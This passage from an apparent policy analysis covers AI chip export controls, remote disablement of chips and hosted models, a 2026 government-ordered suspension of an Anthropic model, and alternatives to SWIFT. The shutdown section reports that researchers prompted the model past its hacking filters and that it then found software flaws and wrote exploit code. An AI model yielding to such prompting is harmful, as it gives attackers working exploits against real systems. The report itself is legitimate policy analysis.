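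The five-year lifetime is more doubtful. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes David Bader, a professor of data science, who puts the failure rate of AI chips at about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, 62 per cent of chips would still work after five years (0.91⁵). Bader thinks a chip is useful for training models for 18 to 24 months, and then for running them for another five years. The article also gives an estimate of five to ten years of physical life but only three to five of economic life.

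Some chips have lasted much longer. Goedecke notes that Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020. These are the companies' own statements about their equipment, not measured retirement rates.

A chip's economic life is a poor guide to how long a country under export controls would use it. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that an owner has no reason to run a working chip once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output can earn. That point comes early for an American company that competes with owners of newer chips. A Chinese company that can't buy newer chips would probably run its old ones until they broke, because it faces less of this competition at home and scarcity raises the price of the compute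 it sells.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how long a stock of chips can remain useful. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The United States had announced a ban on selling that chip to China 14 months earlier.

Whether a target's total compute or its compute relative to a rival's matters more depends on what the controlling government fears. For example, 600,000 chips are ample for China to run an existing model to choose military targets. But if the government fears that China will train the most capable model first, a fall to 15 per cent of its rival's compute could be decisive, unless better algorithms make up the difference.

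The delay also makes a chip cut-off a weak threat in a crisis. Financial sanctions did most of their visible damage to Russia in the first weeks, before it adapted, whereas a chip cut-off does almost nothing at first and more damage each year. Fishman observes that once a war over Taiwan had begun, economic attrition would be of little use unless the war was long.

If a government allows a shipment of chips in exchange for concessions and the target later breaks its promise, the government can normally only withhold the next shipment. By contrast, a government that restores a bank's access to dollars can withdraw it again, and a supplier that rents out compute can cut off the customer's access.

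Chipmaking machines also remain in use after sales stop, and they produce more chips every month. Cutting off the supply of new machines therefore takes even longer to work, although existing ones need spare parts and maintenance. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took this into account in October 2022, when it introduced its first broad controls with little notice. When companies later asked for longer delays before such rules took effect, the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire important chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers (Bureau of Industry and Security 2023). Banks that expect financial sanctions can move their reserves, but they can't stockpile payment services.

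### Why substitutes take so long

A new payment system's main difficulty is recruiting members, because a bank that joins alone has no one to pay through it. A data centre that buys Huawei's chips, by contrast, can use them all even if every other data centre stays with Nvidia.

Farrell and Newman exclude commodity markets from their theory if there are many suppliers and trade needs no shared infrastructure. AI chips have too few suppliers to fit that exclusion. But they don't fit the theory's account of how hubs form very well, since production is concentrated mainly because the chips are so hard to make. Käseberg summarises a framework by Clayton and colleagues in which some goods, such as rare earths, give a country power because of physical constraints. Advanced chips are closer to those goods than to payments.

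Software is a partial exception. Developers have written AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform since 2007, and each additional user makes it more likely that someone has already built a tool others need or fixed a fault they would run into. A company that switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite and retest its programs. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that AI chips can be specialised for particular software. The network effect is weaker than in payments because a large developer can pay its own engineers to make the switch and doesn't need anyone else to switch with it.

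Engineering is the bigger obstacle. In a *New Yorker* article that Farrell quotes, Gideon Lewis-Kraus describes how an EUV machine produces its light. A laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma far hotter than the surface of the sun. Mirrors collect the ultraviolet light, and a constant stream of hydrogen keeps tin off them, because even a nanometre of debris would spoil them. Engineers took decades to make this process work once, and a chip factory has to run it almost without interruption.

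In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) give three reasons why a technology may need a government's attention. One is that it benefits the whole economy, as railways did, so companies invest too little in it. Another is dependence on a concentrated supply that an adversary could cut off. The third is a high barrier to entry, created by economies of scale, accumulated experience and the advantages of being first. They give the example of aircraft engines, where China's producers have government support but still trail the leaders because research is expensive and the skills take a long time to learn. Advanced chips have both a concentrated supply and a high barrier to entry, so China has a strong reason to replace its foreign suppliers but finds it very difficult.

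Their example of dependence is nitrate, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War. Britain's naval blockade stopped imports from Chile, the main supplier, but Germany fought on for four years, largely by expanding a method of making nitrogen compounds from air, which a German company had begun using industrially in 1913. Political will was enough because engineers had already solved the hardest problem, which China has not yet done for EUV lithography.

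A government can build a payment messaging system with known technology, but it can't easily make foreign banks use it or trust the currency behind it. Replacing foreign chips is hard for nearly the opposite reason. China can order its companies to buy domestic products and can spend heavily on factories, but neither solves the technical problem of building a working lithography machine.

### From denial to revenue, 2022 to 2026

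The first broad American controls were meant as denial. On 7 October 2022 the bureau restricted sales to China of both advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which obstructed two of the three routes. The stated purpose was to limit China's development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, including through AI models trained on such chips. A coercive measure would need to specify what change in Chinese policy would end the restrictions, and the rule did not.

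The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia kept the H100's processing power, slowed the connections, and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test, which brought the H800 under control. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies with Chinese parents wherever they operated. The aim was still to deny China the chips, so the bureau would normally refuse licences for China and approve them for most other destinations.

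Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400 was about half the new limit of 4,800 and 15 per cent of an H100's. But the H20 could read its memory faster than an H100, which matters a great deal for running models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

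The restriction was officially meant to deny China the chips, but the administration soon used it for bargaining. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences after all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the restriction had been used as leverage in trade talks with China. That month the administration also lifted restrictions it had imposed only weeks earlier on exports of chip design software.

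In August the aim shifted towards raising revenue. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of what they earned from selling certain chips to China, including the H20. But Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October, partly because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and that the government would take 25 per cent. The bureau's January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP is about 16,000, more than six times that of the H20, whose sale to China the same administration had stopped nine months before the rule.

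An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. The exporter must also exclude military users and give the bureau a list of any remote customers with headquarters or a parent in China. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China, so a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore still faces a presumption of refusal for the same chip.

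The rule also caps the total TPP of a given product that goes to China at 50 per cent of what the seller has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. If Americans have bought a million H200s, China may buy up to 500,000. A chip that Nvidia sold only in China, as it did the H20, would have an allowance of zero.

Under the 50 per cent cap, China can buy less than half as much computing power as American customers do, as long as Americans mostly buy newer chips. Suppose American customers have bought a million H200s, with a TPP of about 16,000 each, and three million B200s, with about 36,000 each. Those chips total about 124 billion TPP. China's 500,000 H200s would provide 8 billion, or about 6 per cent of that. But they would also add about a quarter to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China already has, and each further eligible product has its own allowance.

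The 25 per cent charge comes from a presidential proclamation rather than the bureau's rule. The proclamation, issued in the same week, imposed the charge as a tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips for China incur the tariff because they have to enter the United States for testing.

The January policy therefore combined a weaker form of denial with revenue. Some officials also wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips as leverage in later bargaining. These aims conflict. If an H200 sold for $30,000, the government would collect $7,500 per chip, so it would earn the most by letting China buy as many as the cap allowed. Pham and Scholten report that by the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, the administration had cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies, including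 Tencent and ByteDance. They argue that denial gains time only if enforcement is consistent. The stock example supports their argument, because chips that arrive while a control is relaxed will keep working for years after the government tightens it again.

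## Cutting off compute and models already in use

Remote disablement means stopping chips, cloud services or models from working after customers have received them or begun using them. It would remove the main weakness of chip controls, which is that chips already sold keep running. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could have a hosted AI model switched off worldwide within hours. No government is known to have remotely disabled AI chips in a buyer's own building.

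### From rented chips to owned ones

A supplier can cut off a customer most easily when it still holds the equipment, as a cloud provider does, because it can simply close the customer's account. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the service after Nayara sued in Delhi.

Withdrawing a hosted model affects more people. The model's weights stay on servers the developer controls or rents, and each answer is sent separately, so the developer can stop answering at any time. Companies also build such models into their own products, which can then fail for customers who have no contract with the developer.

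Equipment in the buyer's own building is harder to cut off. A supplier can withhold software updates, spare parts and engineers, but a data centre can keep running the software it already has. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Chinese factories. Less than a year later, Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Suppliers may be able to act faster on some machines by disabling them remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do this to its machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

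A chip that needed a renewable licence would give the supplier the most control over hardware it no longer holds. Before running, the chip would check for a digitally signed licence covering a set period or amount of computing. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner installed a new one. The issuer could therefore stop the chip without contacting it, by not renewing the licence.

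Permits that expire would let a cut-off affect chips already in use, as well as new ones. A country with a million chips that can't get more might retire 200,000 of them in the first year. If every chip also needed a new permit every 90 days, with expiry dates spread evenly, a third would stop working within 30 days after permits stopped being renewed, and all of them within 90.

### The shutdown of June 2026

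On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public and had strict filters against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable past some of its filters. Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

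After the government learned of Amazon's report, officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company instead received an order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. This applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026).

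The letter did not require a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Asking users for a passport at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that requests also come from companies' internal tools and automated agents, so one account may serve staff of many nationalities. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

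On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos, and lifted the restriction on Mythos for Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a short list of government-approved partners.

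The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but rejects harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to test new models and their safeguards.

### Whether access to a model is an export

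Lawyers dispute whether the Commerce Department had the authority to send its June letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence because foreign military intelligence services might obtain its product. That rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also covered a French hospital. The department has regularly sent such letters to chip companies, but usually about specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

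It is also unclear whether someone who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. The department had long held that cloud computing was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

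The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers a narrower theory that particular answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. This theory might justify blocking those answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

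Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick what evidence and criteria the department had used (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit, which left a court with less reason to rule on them. The data centre rule of November 2026 largely avoids the question because it requires licences for the chips, not for access to them.

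### Coercion, denial or safety

The order worked as coercion against Anthropic. Officials wanted the company to withdraw or repair a product, did it serious harm, and relented once it had built a new filter and promised closer cooperation. Allies lost access too, but officials were not coercing them, because they demanded nothing of France or any other government.

Denial fits the order's legal grounds better than it fits the known facts. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if the finding is right, a foreign intelligence service could get most of what the order withheld from other models. A report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos would make denial more plausible, but Tech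 Policy Press notes that the report has a single source.

Safety concerns would explain the timing and the new filter, but not why the order covered only foreigners, since Americans can misuse a model with broken safeguards just as easily. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, published an analysis suggesting that officials used export law because it was the only tool immediately available, which would explain the focus on foreigners. That is the most convincing reading of the wording, but it doesn't explain why officials used the law only on Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly planned no such controls on models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with the company, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Safety was probably a motive, but the record doesn't rule out a wish to punish Anthropic.

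Anthropic knew its accounts but not the citizenship of everyone using them, so it could comply quickly only by switching off the whole model. A bank in New York, by contrast, must know whose accounts it keeps, so it can block one customer without affecting the others. Without the information that the panopticon effect provides, a government can use the chokepoint effect only crudely.

A crude cut-off also gives a government less leverage because it harms its own side. American businesses lost Fable along with everyone else. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the order hurt people who were using the models to defend networks. To cut off hosted models more precisely, a government would probably have to make developers verify users' identities, much as the November rule makes data centres check who owns their customers.

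Allied governments worried more about the United States' power to cut off access than about its motive for doing so. At the G7 summit the following week, President Macron of France called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger of advanced models, but described the order as "strictly nationalist" (Associated Press in Newsday, 2026). He warned that American AI companies might lose value if access could be turned off like a light switch. *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that he also discussed giving allies access through "trusted partners". A member of the European Parliament spoke to Euronews (2026) of "the Anthropic kill switch". Several governments turned with new urgency to sovereign AI programmes.

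### Checking where a chip is

The leading proposal in Congress for chips that buyers own is to verify their location, which would not by itself stop the chips from working. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, so no other computer can answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100 × *t* kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways.

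If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor responds to a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a response but can't make it travel faster than light. Response times are much weaker evidence that a chip has moved, because network congestion also causes delays and a disconnected chip doesn't respond at all.

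Technology for verifying chips' location exists but has had little testing at scale. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, which was initially optional for customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool to prove where their chips are, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

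Fleet Intelligence combines response times with other server data and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Even if these were all B200s, each worth about 2.25 H100s, 100,000 of them would be about 1.4 per cent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". The department could choose location signals or settle for periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects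 that unless inspections are random or at very short notice, a buyer could move equipment before the inspectors arrive.

In mid-November 2026 the act had not become law, and Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act and a physicist who has designed chips, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this, citing MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm the account.

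### Licences built into the chip

Foster wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to prevent chips from starting up without a valid export licence. In November 2026 he still planned a law for the new year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate.

Such a system would need more than a location check does. The chip would have to store a key that its owner can't extract, reliably track time or computing used, and refuse altered software. Many modern chips already have some of these features and run only software signed by the manufacturer. The hard part is protecting these features from an owner who can tamper with the chip in a laboratory and has a government's resources.

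Nvidia's one well-known attempt to limit how owners used its chips went badly. In 2021 it sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by mid-2022 outside programmers had found ways around it on most of the others. A licensing system for AI chips could rely more on hardware, but smugglers would have more to gain by breaking it.

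### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it could resume selling the H20 to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. The agency, which regulates the internet and data security, told Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, meaning hidden ways to access or control it. The agency published no technical evidence, but pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in advanced chips. It also claimed, citing unnamed American experts, that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature.

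Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches either and should not have them, because hackers could exploit any built-in control. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 US plan for encrypted telephones that would have given government agencies spare keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the plan failed. Reber contrasted built-in controls with software for finding a lost phone, which owners can choose to use.

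The accusation may have been partly commercial, since Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But it didn't need a real backdoor to be persuasive, because a bill to track chips was already before Congress. Nvidia's position has also become harder to explain to foreign customers, because some buyers now have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Data centres install the software openly, so it is not a backdoor.

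### An off switch that buyers can see

A government can't threaten a target with an off switch the target doesn't know about. But once buyers know about the switch, even friendly ones have a reason to buy elsewhere. Keeping the switch secret would only delay this until someone found it, and then buyers would distrust every chip from the same country.

Satellite navigation is a useful precedent. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou even though GPS was free, partly because they feared being denied access and partly because they wanted the industry and prestige of having their own systems.

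An off switch would deter some buyers more than others, depending on what they would lose in a shutdown. A company that would lose $500 million, and puts the chance of a shutdown at 2 per cent a year, faces an expected loss of $10 million a year. It would probably still buy Nvidia's chips if the alternatives were much slower. A defence ministry can't treat losing its systems in a war as an ordinary financial loss, so it might accept worse chips to avoid the risk.

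One reply from supporters of hardware controls is to keep the function narrow, so that a chip can report its location but nobody can use the same feature to stop it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that took this approach. The draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and put off more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after further study. Narrow checks might increase sales if they made officials willing to license exports to countries they now consider risky. But manufacturers can change a chip's functions through software updates, so buyers would have to trust that a narrow function would stay narrow.

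If a manufacturer published the security software and the design of the relevant circuits, foreign experts could search them for hidden controls. When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, it said it intended to publish the source code of the part that customers install. Checking that a finished chip matches its published design is much harder, since a B200 contains 208 billion transistors.

Shared keys would stop one government from switching chips off alone, and could form part of a system of shared international control. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and a chip's licence needs signatures from any two of them to renew. Four of the five would have to refuse before the chip stopped. If renewal took four signatures, any two governments could stop the chip by refusing. A low threshold is therefore better for buyers, but it lets two governments keep a chip running against the wishes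 of the other three. The United States would have to give up the power to act alone, which it used in June 2026.

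## Alternatives to SWIFT and the dollar

A government can respond to losing access to dollar payments through evasion or exit, or prepare for that loss with insurance. Evasion means secretly using a hub, such as the dollar payment system, after being barred from it, as Iran does when front companies make payments for it. Exit means moving to an alternative that the hub's controller cannot shut off, such as selling oil for yuan through a bank with no American business. Insurance is an alternative that a government keeps ready but uses little unless it loses the hub, so low volume is a sign of failure for an exit route but not for insurance.

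| Response | Type | Began | Main limits on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSTEX, for Europe's trade with Iran | Attempted exit | 2019 (closed 2023) | Lack of euros, fear of US sanctions |
| Russia's SPFS messages and Mir cards | Insurance until 2022, then exit | 2014–2015 | Foreign banks' fear of secondary sanctions |
| Yuan trade between Russia and China | Exit | Mostly since 2022 | Shortage of yuan, Chinese banks' fear of secondary sanctions |
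| China's CIPS | Insurance | 2015 | Capital controls |
| mBridge digital currency platform | Insurance | 2024 (regular payments) | Few members, little use without China |
| Central bank gold | Insurance | Faster buying since 2022 | Hard to spend |
| Iranian oil for yuan | Exit | 2012 | Few buyers, few uses for the yuan |

### INSTEX

France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX in January 2019, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement. INSTEX was meant to let European companies trade with Iran without moving money into or out of the country. Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medicine to an Iranian hospital, and a French company buys €1 million of Iranian pistachios. The French buyer would pay the German seller through INSTEX, and the hospital would pay the pistachio exporter through a partner institution in Iran.

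In four years INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of medicine in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, voted to dissolve it in March 2023. The UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023) says Iran blocked every later deal for political reasons. An Iranian spokesperson replied that Europe was covering up its failure to become financially independent of the United States, according to the Financial Tribune's *Europe’s Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*.

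Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, whose author had co-written an early proposal for such a company, mostly blames the Europeans. This account is more convincing because it identifies a problem that Iranian cooperation would not have solved. INSTEX could match payments only to the extent that trade in the two directions balanced. European companies stopped buying Iranian oil in May 2019, and from then on Europe sold Iran much more than it bought. If Iranian buyers owe European exporters €10 million and European buyers owe Iranian exporters €2 million, matching covers only €2 million. Paying the other €8 million requires a separate supply of euros, which European governments never arranged.

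Officials at finance ministries and central banks were also wary of Washington, and often resisted helping a project meant to blunt American sanctions. INSTEX's first managing director left over concerns about being associated with what American officials had called a sanctions-busting scheme.

### Russia's own systems

Russia began building domestic payment systems in 2014, when Visa and Mastercard had stopped serving some of its banks and Western governments were discussing whether to remove it from Swift. The central bank created a messaging service called SPFS, and banks issued the first Mir payment cards in December 2015. Both systems were backups until 2022. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations that March, cards kept working inside the country because a Russian company already processed all domestic card payments. By the end of 2023, Mir accounted for more than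 half of card spending in Russia. In October 2023, the central bank also stopped banks from using Swift for domestic transfers.

Neither system has spread far abroad. A foreign bank that joins gains only Russian business and may lose its access to dollars. In September 2022 the US Treasury warned banks against new agreements with Mir's operator, and two large Turkish banks stopped accepting Mir cards within days. The Treasury issued a similar warning about SPFS in November 2024. Russia's central bank still lists promoting Mir among its aims to 2029 (Балакирев, 2026, *Центробанк работает над расширением СБП для переводов за рубеж*).

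SPFS had 584 members in 2024, 579 at the end of 2025 and 573 in mid-2026, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). Most members are Russian, so this small decline may reflect bank closures as much as fear of sanctions. The central bank has hidden the membership list since April 2022 (Interfax, 2025), which makes it harder for the Treasury to find foreign members. Traffic is also hard to track, and the last widely reported figure, for 2020, was about 13 million messages, roughly a fifth of Russian banks' domestic traffic.

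Russia's move to the yuan went much further, because China is both its largest trading partner and the issuer of the currency. *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions* (Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and colleagues, 2023) uses Russian customs records to show that the yuan's share of import invoicing rose from 3 per cent to 20 per cent during 2022. Its share also rose in some of Russia's trade with countries other than China. In late 2025 Russia's finance minister said that roubles and yuan accounted for 99 per cent of settlements with China, on trade worth about $228 billion that year.

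Russian banks have sometimes struggled to get enough yuan. China's capital controls prevent them from borrowing freely there, and many Chinese banks limited their Russian business after the American threats of December 2023. In September 2024 the overnight cost of borrowing yuan in Moscow briefly exceeded 200 per cent a year, or about 550,000 yuan to borrow 100 million for one night.

### CIPS and its links to Swift

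Fishman traces China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) to the sanctions imposed on Russia after it seized Crimea, which convinced Beijing that China could be sanctioned next. CIPS opened in October 2015 with 19 direct participants. By the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, according to 经济日报's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026). CIPS settles payments in yuan, so it is more like New York's CHIPS than Swift, although it also has a messaging service.

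Only direct participants can use that messaging service. If a Brazilian bank is an indirect participant, it sends its instruction over Swift to a direct participant, which makes the payment through CIPS. The EU could therefore obstruct even a yuan payment by having Swift disconnect the Brazilian bank. Steil, in *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*, cites an estimate that 80 per cent of CIPS payments came with Swift messages in 2022. The share has probably fallen since, because the number of direct participants rose by nearly 40 per cent between 2024 and 2026.

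This complicates the usual evidence on the yuan, its share of payments over Swift, which peaked at 4.7 per cent in July 2024 and has since fallen below 3 per cent. Steil attributes the fall to banks moving their messages from Swift to CIPS, rather than to a retreat from the yuan. The timing fits, but the totals don't show which payments moved. *Testimony of Martin Chorzempa before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026) considers the same explanation but says CIPS volumes stalled after mid-2024, until a jump in March 2026.

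That jump coincided with the war in Iran and reports that Tehran was demanding yuan for passage through the Strait of Hormuz. CIPS handled a record average of 920.5 billion yuan a day in March, then 674 billion ($99 billion) in May, according to FXC Intelligence (2026). CHIPS settled about 20 times the May figure on an average day in 2025. 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026) reports that CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. That total does not measure how much trade has moved from the dollar to other currencies, because bond investment alone makes up 46 per cent of cross-border yuan transactions.

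CIPS is already large enough to carry China's trade. China's goods trade totalled about $6.3 trillion in 2025, or roughly $25 billion per working day, a quarter of what CIPS handled daily in May. Other countries' limited use for yuan holds it back. Chorzempa reports that 72 per cent of China's trade in the first half of 2025 was still in other currencies. An exporter can use dollars almost anywhere to buy goods, repay debts or invest, but has fewer choices with yuan and can't be sure of getting money invested in China out again during a crisis.

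China could make the yuan more attractive by relaxing its capital controls, but it has repeatedly prioritized controlling outflows. García Herrero (2026), in *China’s Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System*, describes the result as a closed loop in which Chinese institutions issue yuan assets abroad and other Chinese institutions buy them. Foreigners held about 3.2 trillion yuan of bonds inside China in June 2026, 28 per cent below the peak. That month, China’s central bank announced that foreign central banks could borrow yuan against such bonds instead of having to sell them to raise cash.

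CIPS can still work as insurance. Chorzempa notes that foreign exporters have a reason to try Chinese systems on a small scale, so that they could keep trading if the United States imposed broad financial sanctions on China. Until that happens, exporters have little reason to use these systems more widely.

### mBridge

The mBridge platform could bypass Swift and correspondent banks. Central banks issue digital versions of their currencies on a shared ledger, and commercial banks use them to pay each other directly. China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates developed mBridge with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, and Saudi Arabia joined later.

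By June 2024 the mBridge platform could handle real payments. In October the Bank for International Settlements announced it was handing the project over to its partners. Its head, Agustín Carstens, denied that politics was the reason and rejected the idea that mBridge could help countries get around sanctions. He also said the platform was many years from being ready to operate, Zawya reported.

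By November 2025, Chinese banks were already using mBridge. It had processed 4,047 transactions worth 387.2 billion yuan, or about $55.5 billion, according to Atlantic Council figures reported in The Standard's *China led cross border digital currency platform sees surge*. That cumulative total is a little more than half of what CIPS handled on an average day in May 2026. More than 95 per cent of the value was in yuan, so the other members were hardly using the platform to pay each other.

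Volumes have grown quickly since. *数字人民币借“桥”出海提速* (上海证券报, 2026) puts the total at nearly 500 billion yuan by the end of 2025, with 49 commercial banks taking part, including 21 foreign ones. Six months later, Bank of China alone reported more than 600 billion yuan (朱, 2026, *突破6000亿元！中国银行接连落地多笔百亿级“货币桥”跨境交易*). Very large transfers account for some of this growth. *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform’s largest transfers yet* (Wu, 2026) describes two worth more than $1.7 billion each. The average transaction up to November 2025 was about 96 million yuan, so a few companies can raise the total considerably without many new users.

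Fishman treats mBridge, like CIPS, as a system China could expand quickly in a crisis. Expanding it would protect payments between China and the other members, but a country outside the platform would first have to persuade its central bank to join.

### Gold

A government can hold gold without belonging to a payment network. If it keeps the gold in its own vaults, foreign governments cannot freeze it, as they froze the dollars and euros that Russia's central bank held abroad. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average in the previous decade, according to the World Gold Council. They bought 863 tonnes in 2025, when the price was much higher.

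Gold is harder to spend than to keep because an importer can't pay a supplier with bars. A central bank under sanctions has to find a buyer who will pay for the gold in a useful currency. London's gold market stopped accepting newly refined Russian bars in March 2022, which left Russia with fewer buyers. Gold kept abroad offers little protection. Venezuela's government, for example, has been unable to withdraw its gold from the Bank of England since 2018.

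Rising prices also make the move into gold look larger than it is. Suppose a central bank holds $90 billion in bonds and $10 billion in gold. If the gold price doubles, gold's share rises from 10 per cent to 18 per cent (20 ÷ 110), even though the bank has bought no gold.

### How far states have moved away from the dollar

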